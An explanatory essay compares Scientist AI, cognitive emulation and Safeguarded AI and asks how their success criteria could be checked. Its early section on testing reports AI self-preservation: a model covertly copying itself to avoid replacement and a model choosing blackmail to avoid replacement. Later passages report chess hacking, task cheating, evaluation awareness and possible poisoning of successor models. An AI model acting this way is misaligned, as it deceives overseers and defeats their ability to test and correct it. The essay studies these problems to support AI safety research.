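# How Scientist AI, cognitive emulation and Safeguarded AI define success

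## The three agendas and what counts as an end state

Scientist AI, cognitive emulation and Safeguarded AI are research agendas for building advanced AI whose safety would not rest mainly on testing finished models. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, leads Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal. Conjecture, a company in London, proposed cognitive emulation. Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Their proponents define success differently. LawZero wants a predictor with no goals of its own, and Conjecture wants systems whose limits people know in advance. ARIA set out to show that AI could work in critical industries under a mathematical guarantee about harm.

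### How frontier laboratories build models, and the trouble with tests

Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make their models in broadly the same way. They first train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the network's answers or actions and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Staff and outside evaluators test the result for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the company releases it, increasingly as a system that carries out long tasks with software tools. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) summarises the training method as "big pretrained models + finetuning + RL + other junk".

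Nobody writes the program that training produces, and engineers can read every number in the network without knowing what computation it performs. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone understanding how "Magic", and it objects to the usual method because each gain in ability comes from adding more Magic. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a model's average prediction error from its size and training data, but not to forecast which abilities will appear. People kept finding new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. Tests cover only what the testers thought to look for, so on Conjecture's account developers can't know when a system's abilities have become dangerous.

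Bengio worries more about how AI systems behave. *Introducing LawZero* describes an experiment in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced and covertly copied its code into the system where its successor would run. Another model, facing defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win. Bengio also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Such cases cast doubt on tests, because a system that can deceive its developers may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

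If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes roughly three million trials without a failure. The inference also requires the trials to resemble actual use, and they don't if the model recognises tests or if new users bring new purposes. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page concluded that current techniques "can't be relied upon empirically to ensure safety".

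Testing is still useful. The blackmail case on Bengio's list comes from a system card, the report that Anthropic published with the model, so the company's own tests caught the behaviour. But the critics deny that passing many tests can establish that a system lacks such behaviour. Their objection is strongest for systems powerful enough that a single failure could be irreversible.

### Agents, posteriors and proofs

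A system is an agent if it selects its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world, and non-agentic otherwise. A weather service that announces a 30% chance of rain because its data point to 30% is only predicting. If it announces 60% so that more people will carry umbrellas, it is acting as an agent, even though its output is still just a number. Because the distinction depends on how a system arrives at its output, knowing that a system only produces text is not enough to tell whether it is an agent.

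The honest forecaster's number has a precise counterpart in probability theory, the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a prior and a dataset by the rules of probability. Suppose that 1% of valves are faulty, and that an inspection flags 90% of faulty valves and 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 valves, the inspection flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so the probability that a flagged valve is faulty is 90/585, or about 15%. The prior is 1% and the posterior is about 15%. The posterior is an attractive training target for a system that should have no wishes, because it doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

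Proofs of safety also require a world model, a mathematical account of the environment in which an AI system will act, and a specification, a formal statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. For example, suppose a water tank holds 100 litres. Each minute, between 0 and 3 litres flow in, and 5 flow out if the valve is open. This description is the world model. A controller opens the valve whenever the level is above 90 litres. The specification is that the level never passes 100 litres.

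We can prove that the controller meets this specification by showing that a level of 93 or less stays at 93 or less. If the level is 90 or below, the valve is shut and the water rises by at most 3 litres in a minute, so it reaches at most 93. If the level is between 90 and 93, the valve removes 5 litres in a minute while at most 3 come in, so the level falls. The number 93 and these two cases together form a proof certificate. Finding a certificate may take ingenuity, but a small trusted program can check it. The proof covers only the tank as described, so it doesn't apply if a burst main delivers 20 litres a minute.

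The specifications in Safeguarded AI are usually probabilistic. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. For the tank, that might mean adding no more than a one-in-a-million chance of an overflow each year.

### Who runs the agendas, and what they propose

Bengio took up the research direction behind Scientist AI in 2023 and launched LawZero in June 2025, with himself as president and scientific director. LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of more than 15 researchers and early donations from the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, among others. It had raised US$30 million by then and more than US$35 million by that August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026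 Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum, which LawZero (2026) describes as "up to" C$300 million. Part of it will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The core of the proposed system is a Predictor, a trained component without memory or goals that estimates the Bayesian posterior for statements in natural language, given other statements. It would treat what people write as evidence that they wrote it, not as truth. A guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate the risk of harm from each action an untrusted agent proposes, and block the action if the estimate were too high. Scientist AI succeeds if no hidden aim distorts the Predictor's estimates and they are close enough to the posterior for people to rely on them in this way.

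Conjecture, a company founded by Connor Leahy, published its proposal for cognitive emulation in February 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, a machine-written profile, dates the founding to 2021 and puts the company's main investment round at more than $30 million, though both figures are best treated as rough. Conjecture proposes building AI from parts that reproduce human ways of reasoning, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The emulation is logical rather than physical, so it would not involve simulating neurons. A part may contain a neural network as long as its builders keep track of where the Magic is and use as little of it as possible. On its later web page, Conjecture describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly, and assembling systems component by component. It left most technical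 detail out of the 2023 proposal, saying that other developers were racing towards more powerful AI. The success criterion is boundedness, meaning that one can say in advance what a system cannot do.

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, launched it as programme director. He is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its start, is director. The original plan was to have AI systems help people write world models and specifications, and to let an AI system into a power grid or supply chain only if it had a proof certificate showing that it met its specification. The gatekeeper is the workflow that enforces this condition. Success meant a useful system operating in a safety-critical industry with such a certificate. In May 2026 ARIA shifted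 the programme towards open-source verification tools and cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure.

### Links between the agendas

Bengio has worked on both Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) announced his appointment that August, to advise the whole programme, especially on its machine learning and its applications. His own agenda was then called Cautious Scientist AI. ARIA described it as closely aligned with the gatekeeper, and cited a position paper by Dalrymple, Bengio and others that groups both approaches as "Guaranteed Safe AI". The team list on the programme's current page does not include him.

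Scientist AI's guardrail and Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper both stand between an untrusted AI system and the world, but they rely on different evidence. The guardrail acts on a probability estimated for each proposed action, so an error in the Predictor's estimate would defeat it. The gatekeeper acts on a proof about a whole system, checked before the system is deployed, which leaves it exposed to errors in the world model or the specification.

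The evidence for a link between Conjecture and ARIA is thinner. A grants aggregator lists Conjecture as the holder of a 2025 ARIA grant titled "Cognitive Emulation: Our Path to Safeguarded AI", but the listing is unconfirmed. The title would fit one call from that year, in which ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams funding for one or two full-time staff over three and a half months to write a full proposal for the programme's machine-learning work. ARIA later cancelled that part of the programme, according to the funding section of its *Safeguarded AI* site. If Conjecture did hold such a grant, it most likely paid for a proposal rather than a working system. The grant would show that Conjecture saw its method as a possible route to ARIA's goal, but it would be weak evidence that ARIA agreed.

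### End states

An end state is the situation in which an agenda's proponents would call its work done, or done well enough for the next step to be safe. The definition includes a next step because none of these agendas describes its own product as final. Conjecture calls boundable systems a step towards a full solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, and says nobody should leave such systems unsupervised to look after humanity's interests. Bengio hopes eventually to build safe agents on a trustworthy predictor. Ammann defines the Safeguarded AI programme's success "in the narrow sense" as credible demonstrations before the end of 2027. Ammann also describes a deeper ambition, a world in which formal verification is cheap, trusted and widely used, which the programme could fail to achieve even if it delivered every project on time.

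A research milestone is a result that brings an end state nearer without reaching it. In July 2026, for example, LawZero released a paper with a new mathematical framework for Scientist AI, under the headline *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. A theorem about an ideal predictor is progress, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained a predictor it applies to. Similarly, verifying one component of a piece of security software shows that the method works on that component, but people may reasonably disagree about what else it will work on.

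Permission to deploy one model is narrower still. A proof certificate for a grid controller would justify switching on only that controller, in that grid, under that specification. It would not apply to the next controller, or to a company elsewhere that deploys its systems without a certificate. Frontier laboratories make such decisions each time they release a model, and a long series of sound decisions does not necessarily produce a method that keeps working as models grow stronger.

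The acute risk period is the time during which a misaligned or misused AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so whether it has ended depends on every capable system in existence and on the people who control them. Conjecture is the most explicit of the three about how its end state relates to the end of this period. It proposes to end the period before anyone deploys the first artificial general intelligence, by using bounded systems to speed up research on the hard problems that stand in the way, including more formal methods of aligning AI far beyond human ability. It concedes that cognitive emulation does nothing to stop a malicious or negligent user. Conjecture could therefore reach its end state, with systems as bounded as it hoped, and the acute risk period could still continue because somebody misused those systems or a competitor built an unbounded one.

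A success criterion is the stated property or threshold used to tell whether an end state has been reached. For example, "the tank overflows with a probability of at most one in a million a year" is a criterion, but "safe AI" is too vague to be one. A criterion is checkable if some procedure can show whether it is met, using evidence available before the decision to build. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that a design was safe, but it would arrive long after that decision.

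## What makes a success criterion checkable

A criterion can be checkable in some respects and not in others. It might have an exact threshold that nobody knows how to test, or a good test that only the developer can run. Five questions separate these cases, and the later comparison of the agendas relies on them:

1. Does the criterion name a property and a threshold?
2. Is there a procedure that returns pass or fail?
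3. Can evidence confirm the criterion, or only refute it?
4. Can an outsider run the check before the system is dangerous?
5. If a system passes the check, how much of the safety claim still rests on assumptions?

### Applying the questions

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. Assessments expressed in words are often not explicit enough. In 2026 Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change shows which way the company's view moved, but "low" doesn't specify a rate that later evidence could exceed.

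"The AI shares our values" is hard to check as a success criterion because people disagree about what their values are, and nobody has a pass-or-fail test for whether a trained network shares them. The criterion is still relevant to harm, since much of the worry about a powerful system would go away if the system met it.

A valid proof can have the opposite fault, where it meets a precise criterion that outsiders can check but leaves almost all of the safety claim resting on assumptions. For example, a programmer could prove that the software in the water-tank controller never crashes, and anyone could check the proof in seconds. But the same proof would hold for a controller written to flood the building.

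It is often much easier to show that a criterion has not been met than to show that it has. One harmful answer disproves the claim "this model never helps anyone make a nerve agent", but no finite number of refusals can prove it. ARIA makes this point about evaluations in its programme thesis, saying that finding no problem gives "very little confidence" that other prompts would not expose one. ARIA would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition. A test that can only show failure can still stop a bad release, but it can't show that anyone has reached an end state.

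Outsiders need time and access to check whether a success criterion has been met. Until recently, external evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a misaligned model could already have tried to poison its successor while the company was using it internally. Access is difficult because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence comes from real conversations, which laboratories usually can't share for privacy reasons. Some outsiders are now getting more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, for its staff to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations on site. A proof certificate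 is easier to share. An outsider can check it before anyone switches the system on, provided the developer also shares the world model, the specification and a description of the system.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

The 3/*n* limit mentioned earlier follows from the probability of a perfect run. If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect run has a 5% chance, so we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

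A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure has to plan about 47,000 trials.

These numbers are manageable for a chatbot that answers in seconds and has an automatic grader, but hopelessly large for rare catastrophes. Suppose copies of an agent carry out ten million tasks a day, and people would accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year. The failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 365 billion tasks. Showing this would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a catastrophe, 300 times the number of tasks the copies would perform in that year.

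*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem for a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would still take 114 years.

Testing may not show whether combined safeguards fail independently, so a very low failure rate calculated on that assumption is hard to verify. If three versions of a program vote on every output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in three billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, engineers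 could test for a century and most likely never see one. They would then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have expected if the versions failed independently. An AI developer who multiplies together the failure rates of a model's refusals, a content filter and a monitor is also assuming that they fail independently.

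Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion and then sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The program therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving a further period as long as the test. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours, the observer needs roughly a billion hours of testing, or strong grounds for trusting it before the test begins.

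A good record with earlier products supplies only limited prior trust of this kind. If we again assume initial ignorance, *n* successes in *n* attempts give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. A laboratory that had built ten safe models would have an 11 in 12 chance of building another safe one, assuming that the new model resembles the old ones.

Even a long enough run of trials is evidence of reliability only if the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. An AI model's environment changes whenever people connect it to new tools, and the model itself changes when they retrain it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that any repair to a program may introduce a new fault, and that only another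 long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Strictly, then, retraining a model resets the count of failure-free trials to zero.

OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to actual use. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes recent conversations with a deployed model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. This improves on invented test questions, but it can't include uses that people discover only after release.

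### Models that recognise tests

Many AI models, unlike valves and flight computers, can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. It scored each model by the probability that the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three proprietary families the newest model did best. This measures how well models recognise tests when asked, but not whether they act on that recognition unprompted.

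The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and a false description of the objective moved the rate in the opposite direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects when they added or removed a model's stated belief that it was in a test.

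Some newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. For the related model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

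Certification is harder when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, but otherwise acts as it would in real use. Only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials then provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, more trials won't help. The evaluator doesn't know the true fraction and can't simply read it from the model's reasoning, since Anthropic found that awareness in its Mythos 5 model was "not always verbalized". Models that behave worse in tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, are less alarming, but their test results are no better as estimates of real use.

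A clean result from such a model therefore needs a second claim to support it. According to the *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic argued for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by claiming that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and separately that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Apollo Research tried to assess the same model but could not produce meaningful results because evaluation awareness was too high, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*.

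Developers can look inside the network instead. Anthropic suppressed one of Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. This technique gives a better estimate of how the model acts when it believes the stakes are real, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most outsiders don't have.

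### The case against demanding checkable criteria

People may pursue what they can measure instead of what matters. If a company rewards its engineers when their models pass a test, the engineers will tend to produce models that pass, whether or not those models have the property the test was meant to detect. Researchers may also neglect problems that lack neat criteria. On this view, the crash-free tank controller is a fair example of what a demand for checkable criteria leads to.

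Thresholds can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* recounts that, in one experimental setup, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster on a task where the threshold was 100. Anthropic then based its conclusion about the model's autonomy mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. The test may have stopped tracking autonomy, and people who worked with the model may have known more, but a threshold that a developer can set aside after a model crosses it doesn't constrain the developer. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, sensibly concludes that if passing every test for a property isn't enough to presume the property, the developer needed better tests.

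Mature engineering fields rely on judgement too. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discuss sets no numerical failure rates for software, because no method of estimating them inspired enough confidence. Certifiers look instead for good practice and thorough documentation. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. If regulators accept informed judgement for airliners, asking more of AI may seem unreasonable.

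But experts in these fields have had a good deal of evidence on which to base their judgements. Littlewood and Strigini accept that qualitative certification was sometimes reasonable for older hardware, because the designs were simple and engineers changed them gradually. Investigators can also study a crash and correct the rest of the fleet. Developers of advanced AI have much less evidence, since new models bring unfamiliar abilities and the worst failures might leave nobody able to correct anything.

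People who rely on judgement must still say what they are judging. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role, so they want a formal treatment of how confident experts are in their claims. If an expert is 90% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 and says so, colleagues can dispute the claim and later evidence can count against it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the use of their earlier argument to defend certification by good practice alone. They complained that hardly anyone had collected evidence on how well the recommended practices worked, or on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

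Displacement is a real danger, but it comes from treating a pass as the whole safety claim. Asking what still rests on assumptions guards against this. British nuclear guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite in their 1993 paper, show how a modest criterion can work. Designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 representative trials without a failure could support. If the plant needs to be safer than that, they have to add separate protection.

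## Cognitive emulation and the criterion of boundedness

Conjecture defines success by what an AI system could do, not by how often it fails. Its February 2023 proposal aimed for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). Conjecture believes that systems whose limits people know in advance are far simpler to make than directly aligned AGIs.

For example, a company could let an AI system process invoices without determining whether the system shared the company's values, provided the company knew that the system was unable to write malware or persuade an employee to send money abroad. It is hard to know this before the system has a chance to do either.

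### Magic and the human range

Magic, Conjecture's word for computation that nobody understands, hinders such knowledge, so Conjecture would label any Magic it couldn't avoid. It compares this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. A Rust programmer who needs to bypass this protection has to mark the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

The rest of the system would reason in human-like steps, partly so that people can follow them. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture promised systems whose workings users could read in plain language, edit and correct. Human-like steps should also fail in familiar ways. Conjecture claims that people have long experience of the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well. It doesn't think that humans are inherently aligned, or that human thinking would hold up under extreme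 conditions.

Conjecture wants to keep AI capability in a roughly human range for a similar reason. Laws and institutions assume limits on what people can do. Fraud laws, for instance, work partly because a con artist can talk to only a few victims at a time. Conjecture argues that ordinary regulation would fail for AGI because nobody can ensure that an AGI stays within such limits. If AI systems stayed within them, existing courts, audits and workplace rules could keep working.

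Early readers of the proposal pointed out that human-like reasoning isn't necessarily safe. Companies consist of people and still behave recklessly, and Conjecture itself cited a race between AI developers as its reason for secrecy. In Conjecture's defence, it asks only that a system be about as safe as a person, and societies have learned to limit much of the harm that human failures cause. Food and medicine, for example, are much safer than they were in Victorian times. But regulators had decades to achieve this, and AI systems, unlike the people they regulated, could copy themselves.

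Speed and copying are a serious problem for the idea of a human range. A commenter on *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked whether an AI that writes at a human level, but produces long texts in seconds and never stops, is still within the human range. A thousand copies of a human-level system, each running a thousand times as fast as a person, would do a million years of human thinking every year, even though each step might be one that a person could have taken. Conjecture's 2023 introduction rules out "autonomous agents or swarms", which would help, but it doesn't limit speed or the number of copies.

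Imitating people may also bring in Magic. Strong chess players find many of their moves by intuition they can't fully explain, and Conjecture accepts that much human intuition counts as Magic. A system that played chess well for human reasons would need a component to supply that intuition, most likely a neural network. Conjecture expects to need some Magic but doesn't say how much would be too much.

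### What boundedness requires

According to the 2023 proposal, a successful system would meet five conditions:

- People can understand and build its components.
- It contains little enough Magic that people can put bounds on its capabilities and their consequences.
- People understand it well enough to ensure that its behaviour and capabilities don't suddenly change.
- It stays in a roughly human range of capability, and when in doubt it fails as humans do.
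- A careful user can direct it to many useful tasks without it becoming dangerous.

These conditions limit capability and sudden change, and require a causal account of why the system succeeds. Conjecture gives no numerical threshold for any of them.

Ordinary tests can't establish the limit on a system's capability, because they show only what it has already done. The closest the proposal comes to a procedure is a substitution test, which Conjecture calls a "litmus test". It should be possible to replace the people in any scheme with cognitive emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. If a hospital's billing office began to act very differently after such a replacement, the new system would not be a cognitive emulation. A month without such a change would show much less, because the system might still have abilities that billing never required.

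Sudden change matters to Conjecture because its founder, Connor Leahy, expected it. Jimenez (2023), in *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, summarises a December 2022 conversation in which Leahy named discontinuities as a core difficulty of alignment, meaning that capabilities would rise rapidly and behaviour would diverge far from what developers were aiming for. Developers can look for jumps by plotting a system's scores after every modification, but this only detects jumps after they happen, and Conjecture wants to rule them out beforehand.

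Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) questioned whether understanding a system would be enough for this. Neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child was able to do now, but not necessarily what the same person would be able to do at 30. A developer could reply that engineers can stop an AI system's components from learning once the system is in use. This reply works for a fixed system, but Conjecture later took an interest in systems that keep adding to their own library of skills.

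The causal account is supposed to make the other two limits possible. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate the load that would break it. Conjecture hopes to predict the limits of an AI system in the same way, and in its 2023 introduction it promises "guarantees about what the system will do, why it will do it". But bridge engineers have a theory of materials, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a collection of reasoning steps can achieve. There is also no accepted measure of how much Magic a system contains. Counting the steps that use a neural network could mislead, because one step that decides whom to pay may matter more than 19 that format the invoice.

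The condition about directing a system to new tasks is also uncertain. Conjecture observes that people can apply themselves to fairly arbitrary goals, and it expects that designers can mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees replied that redirecting a person often changes their incentives rather than their goals. They asked how anyone would change the goals of an equally intelligent and powerful neighbour. This objection is much weaker if desires can be separated from human-like thinking, but Conjecture did not demonstrate that they can.

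### Twenty steps that each work 99% of the time

Splitting a task into small steps makes a system easier to understand but does not by itself bound the system. Suppose a company splits the preparation of a market report into 20 steps and gives each to a small model that is right 99% of the time. If the report is correct only when every step is, and errors are independent, the probability of a correct report is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

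To raise this to 99%, the company would need models that each fail about once in 2,000 attempts. Checking the steps is probably easier. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten and has those steps redone correctly, the error rate of each step falls to 0.1%, and about 98% of reports come out right. An advantage of Conjecture's approach is that the reviewer can also see which step went wrong, whereas a single large model that was right 82% of the time might not show where it went wrong.

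But 82% is only the probability that the system completes its intended task. It doesn't limit what happens in the other 18% of cases, which might include a wrong total in one report and a leak of confidential data in another. It also doesn't cover what the same 20 models could do in a different arrangement. If any model can fill any of the 20 places, there are 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) possible sequences, and the company has measured one. Models that search the web, write text and send messages can produce a market report or run a phishing campaign.

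Making each step more reliable can also extend what the system can do. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 69 steps has an even chance of finishing without an error. At 99.9%, a chain of 693 steps has the same chance. The improvement that makes the report more dependable therefore also allows plans ten times as long. Charlotte, one of the three people who discussed the proposal for *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, holds that humans and advanced AIs can both in principle compute anything computable, so what matters is whether a system can do something in a feasible time and with few enough errors. Predicting how error rates will fall as a system learns seems about as hard for an understandable AI as for any other.

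Restricting a system's outputs can set a real upper limit on what it can do. If its only output is one of four labels, it can't write a phishing email, however capable its components are. Engineers can check this before switching the system on, without understanding the models. But a system for general office work has to write free text and use a network, so its limit has to come from knowledge of what its reasoning can and can't accomplish, which Conjecture hoped to gain.

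### Bounded parts and unbounded wholes

In computer hardware, the limits of the parts may be a poor guide to the limits of the whole. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Few components are better understood or can do less by themselves, yet engineers can build the logic of any digital computer from NAND gates alone. Any limit on such a machine must come from how its designers connect the gates and what they allow it to run.

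Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, had raised a similar worry in December 2022, two months before the company published its proposal. He did so in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a debate with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Alfour feared that a model with access to notes and tools would become part of a larger system, and that much of the thinking would then happen outside the model. Researchers who studied the model's internals might learn how it represented its tools but miss the reasoning that proved fatal.

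Christiano accepted that a model with even a tool as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways that differ qualitatively from what happens inside it. He also agreed that the combined system could deliberately disempower everyone without the model representing that fact internally.

But Christiano doubted this was the main source of difficulty, and called the argument "buck-passing". If one AI is hard to align only because it will build or join a bigger system that is hard to align, somebody still has to explain why the bigger system is hard to align. Christiano also expected that, by the time the problem became severe, AI systems would be better than people at reasoning about it. Alfour thought the problem could become severe very quickly, because AI systems learn and interact with their surroundings much faster than humans.

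Alfour's argument counts against cognitive emulation as well as against ordinary models. If a network and a notepad can together do thinking that neither does alone, so can a collection of small models that each look harmless. Conjecture might answer, along the lines of Christiano's reply, that the danger has to enter somewhere, so developers should look for the connection that introduces it. They would have a better chance of finding it in a cognitive emulation, where the connections are readable code, than among the billions of numbers in a large network.

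Conjecture's 2023 introduction relies on a person to do this checking. It describes a "meta-system" with a human in the loop that could reliably build a component for any human-level task. Such a system would be very general, and the human would have to notice when a series of reasonable-looking components added up to something dangerous. The assembled system could still be bounded, but Conjecture would have to establish that, and do so again whenever someone added a component that could interact with the others.

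### From cognitive emulation to cognitive software

By the end of 2024, Conjecture was presenting its agenda as a kind of software engineering. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) loosely define cognitive software as instructions you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but that ordinary code can't yet carry out. They complain that developers of neural networks can't test each part in isolation, as other programmers can, and that fixing one failure often causes another. Their five-phase plan starts with basic infrastructure and a new programming language, moves on to building larger systems and teaching models in a controlled way, and reaches cognitive emulation only in the last phase.

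The first phase produced Tactics, a platform for writing and running small AI programs. In the roadmap's example, one line of code prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal. The line is easy to read and shows exactly where the program uses Magic. But the model produces the whole answer, and users can choose among models from several providers. Tactics therefore helps people keep track of Magic without reducing how much of it they use. Conjecture also released CTAC, a language partway between conventional code and prompts, which Leahy and Alfour describe as an "early proof of concept". They were considering features to track uncertainty through a program and limit the context each model receives.

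Their plan for larger systems is inspired by Voyager, a system by other researchers in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft. GPT-4 writes short programs called skills, and later skills can reuse earlier ones. GPT-4 acts in the game only through these programs, so people can read everything Voyager has learned to do. Leahy and Alfour then imagine a version that controls the keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer. They concede that by default there would be "no bound on what such a system might learn or do".

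Leahy and Alfour think Voyager would need little more to be bounded, because people could read its skills, measure their complexity and check them before, during and after use. This seems optimistic, because a growing library can become hard to understand even when every entry is short. Voyager's early skills had sensible names such as "mineCoalOre", but later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2", and Leahy and Alfour themselves call these later skills badly abstracted "slop".

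One measure they want to revive is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. A program that runs straight from start to finish scores 1, and each simple yes-or-no branch adds 1. The measure is exact, anyone can compute it, and a low score usually means that code is easier to review. But a program with a single command that deletes every file on a computer also scores 1, because the measure describes how complicated the code is, which is a poor guide to how much it can do. The measure also leaves out what happens inside any language model that the code calls.

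The fourth phase would deal with the model itself. Leahy and Alfour want a way to add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model has generalised from it, and undo the change if the result is unwelcome. Ideally they would start from an "empty language model", trained on patterns of language and reasoning but not on facts. This comes closest to the causal account that boundedness requires, because developers would know what a model had learned and where it had learned it. Conjecture couldn't afford to build such a model, so it worked on fine-tuning existing ones. Leahy and Alfour report "significant progress" but describe no experiments or results.

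### Conjecture's record by 2026

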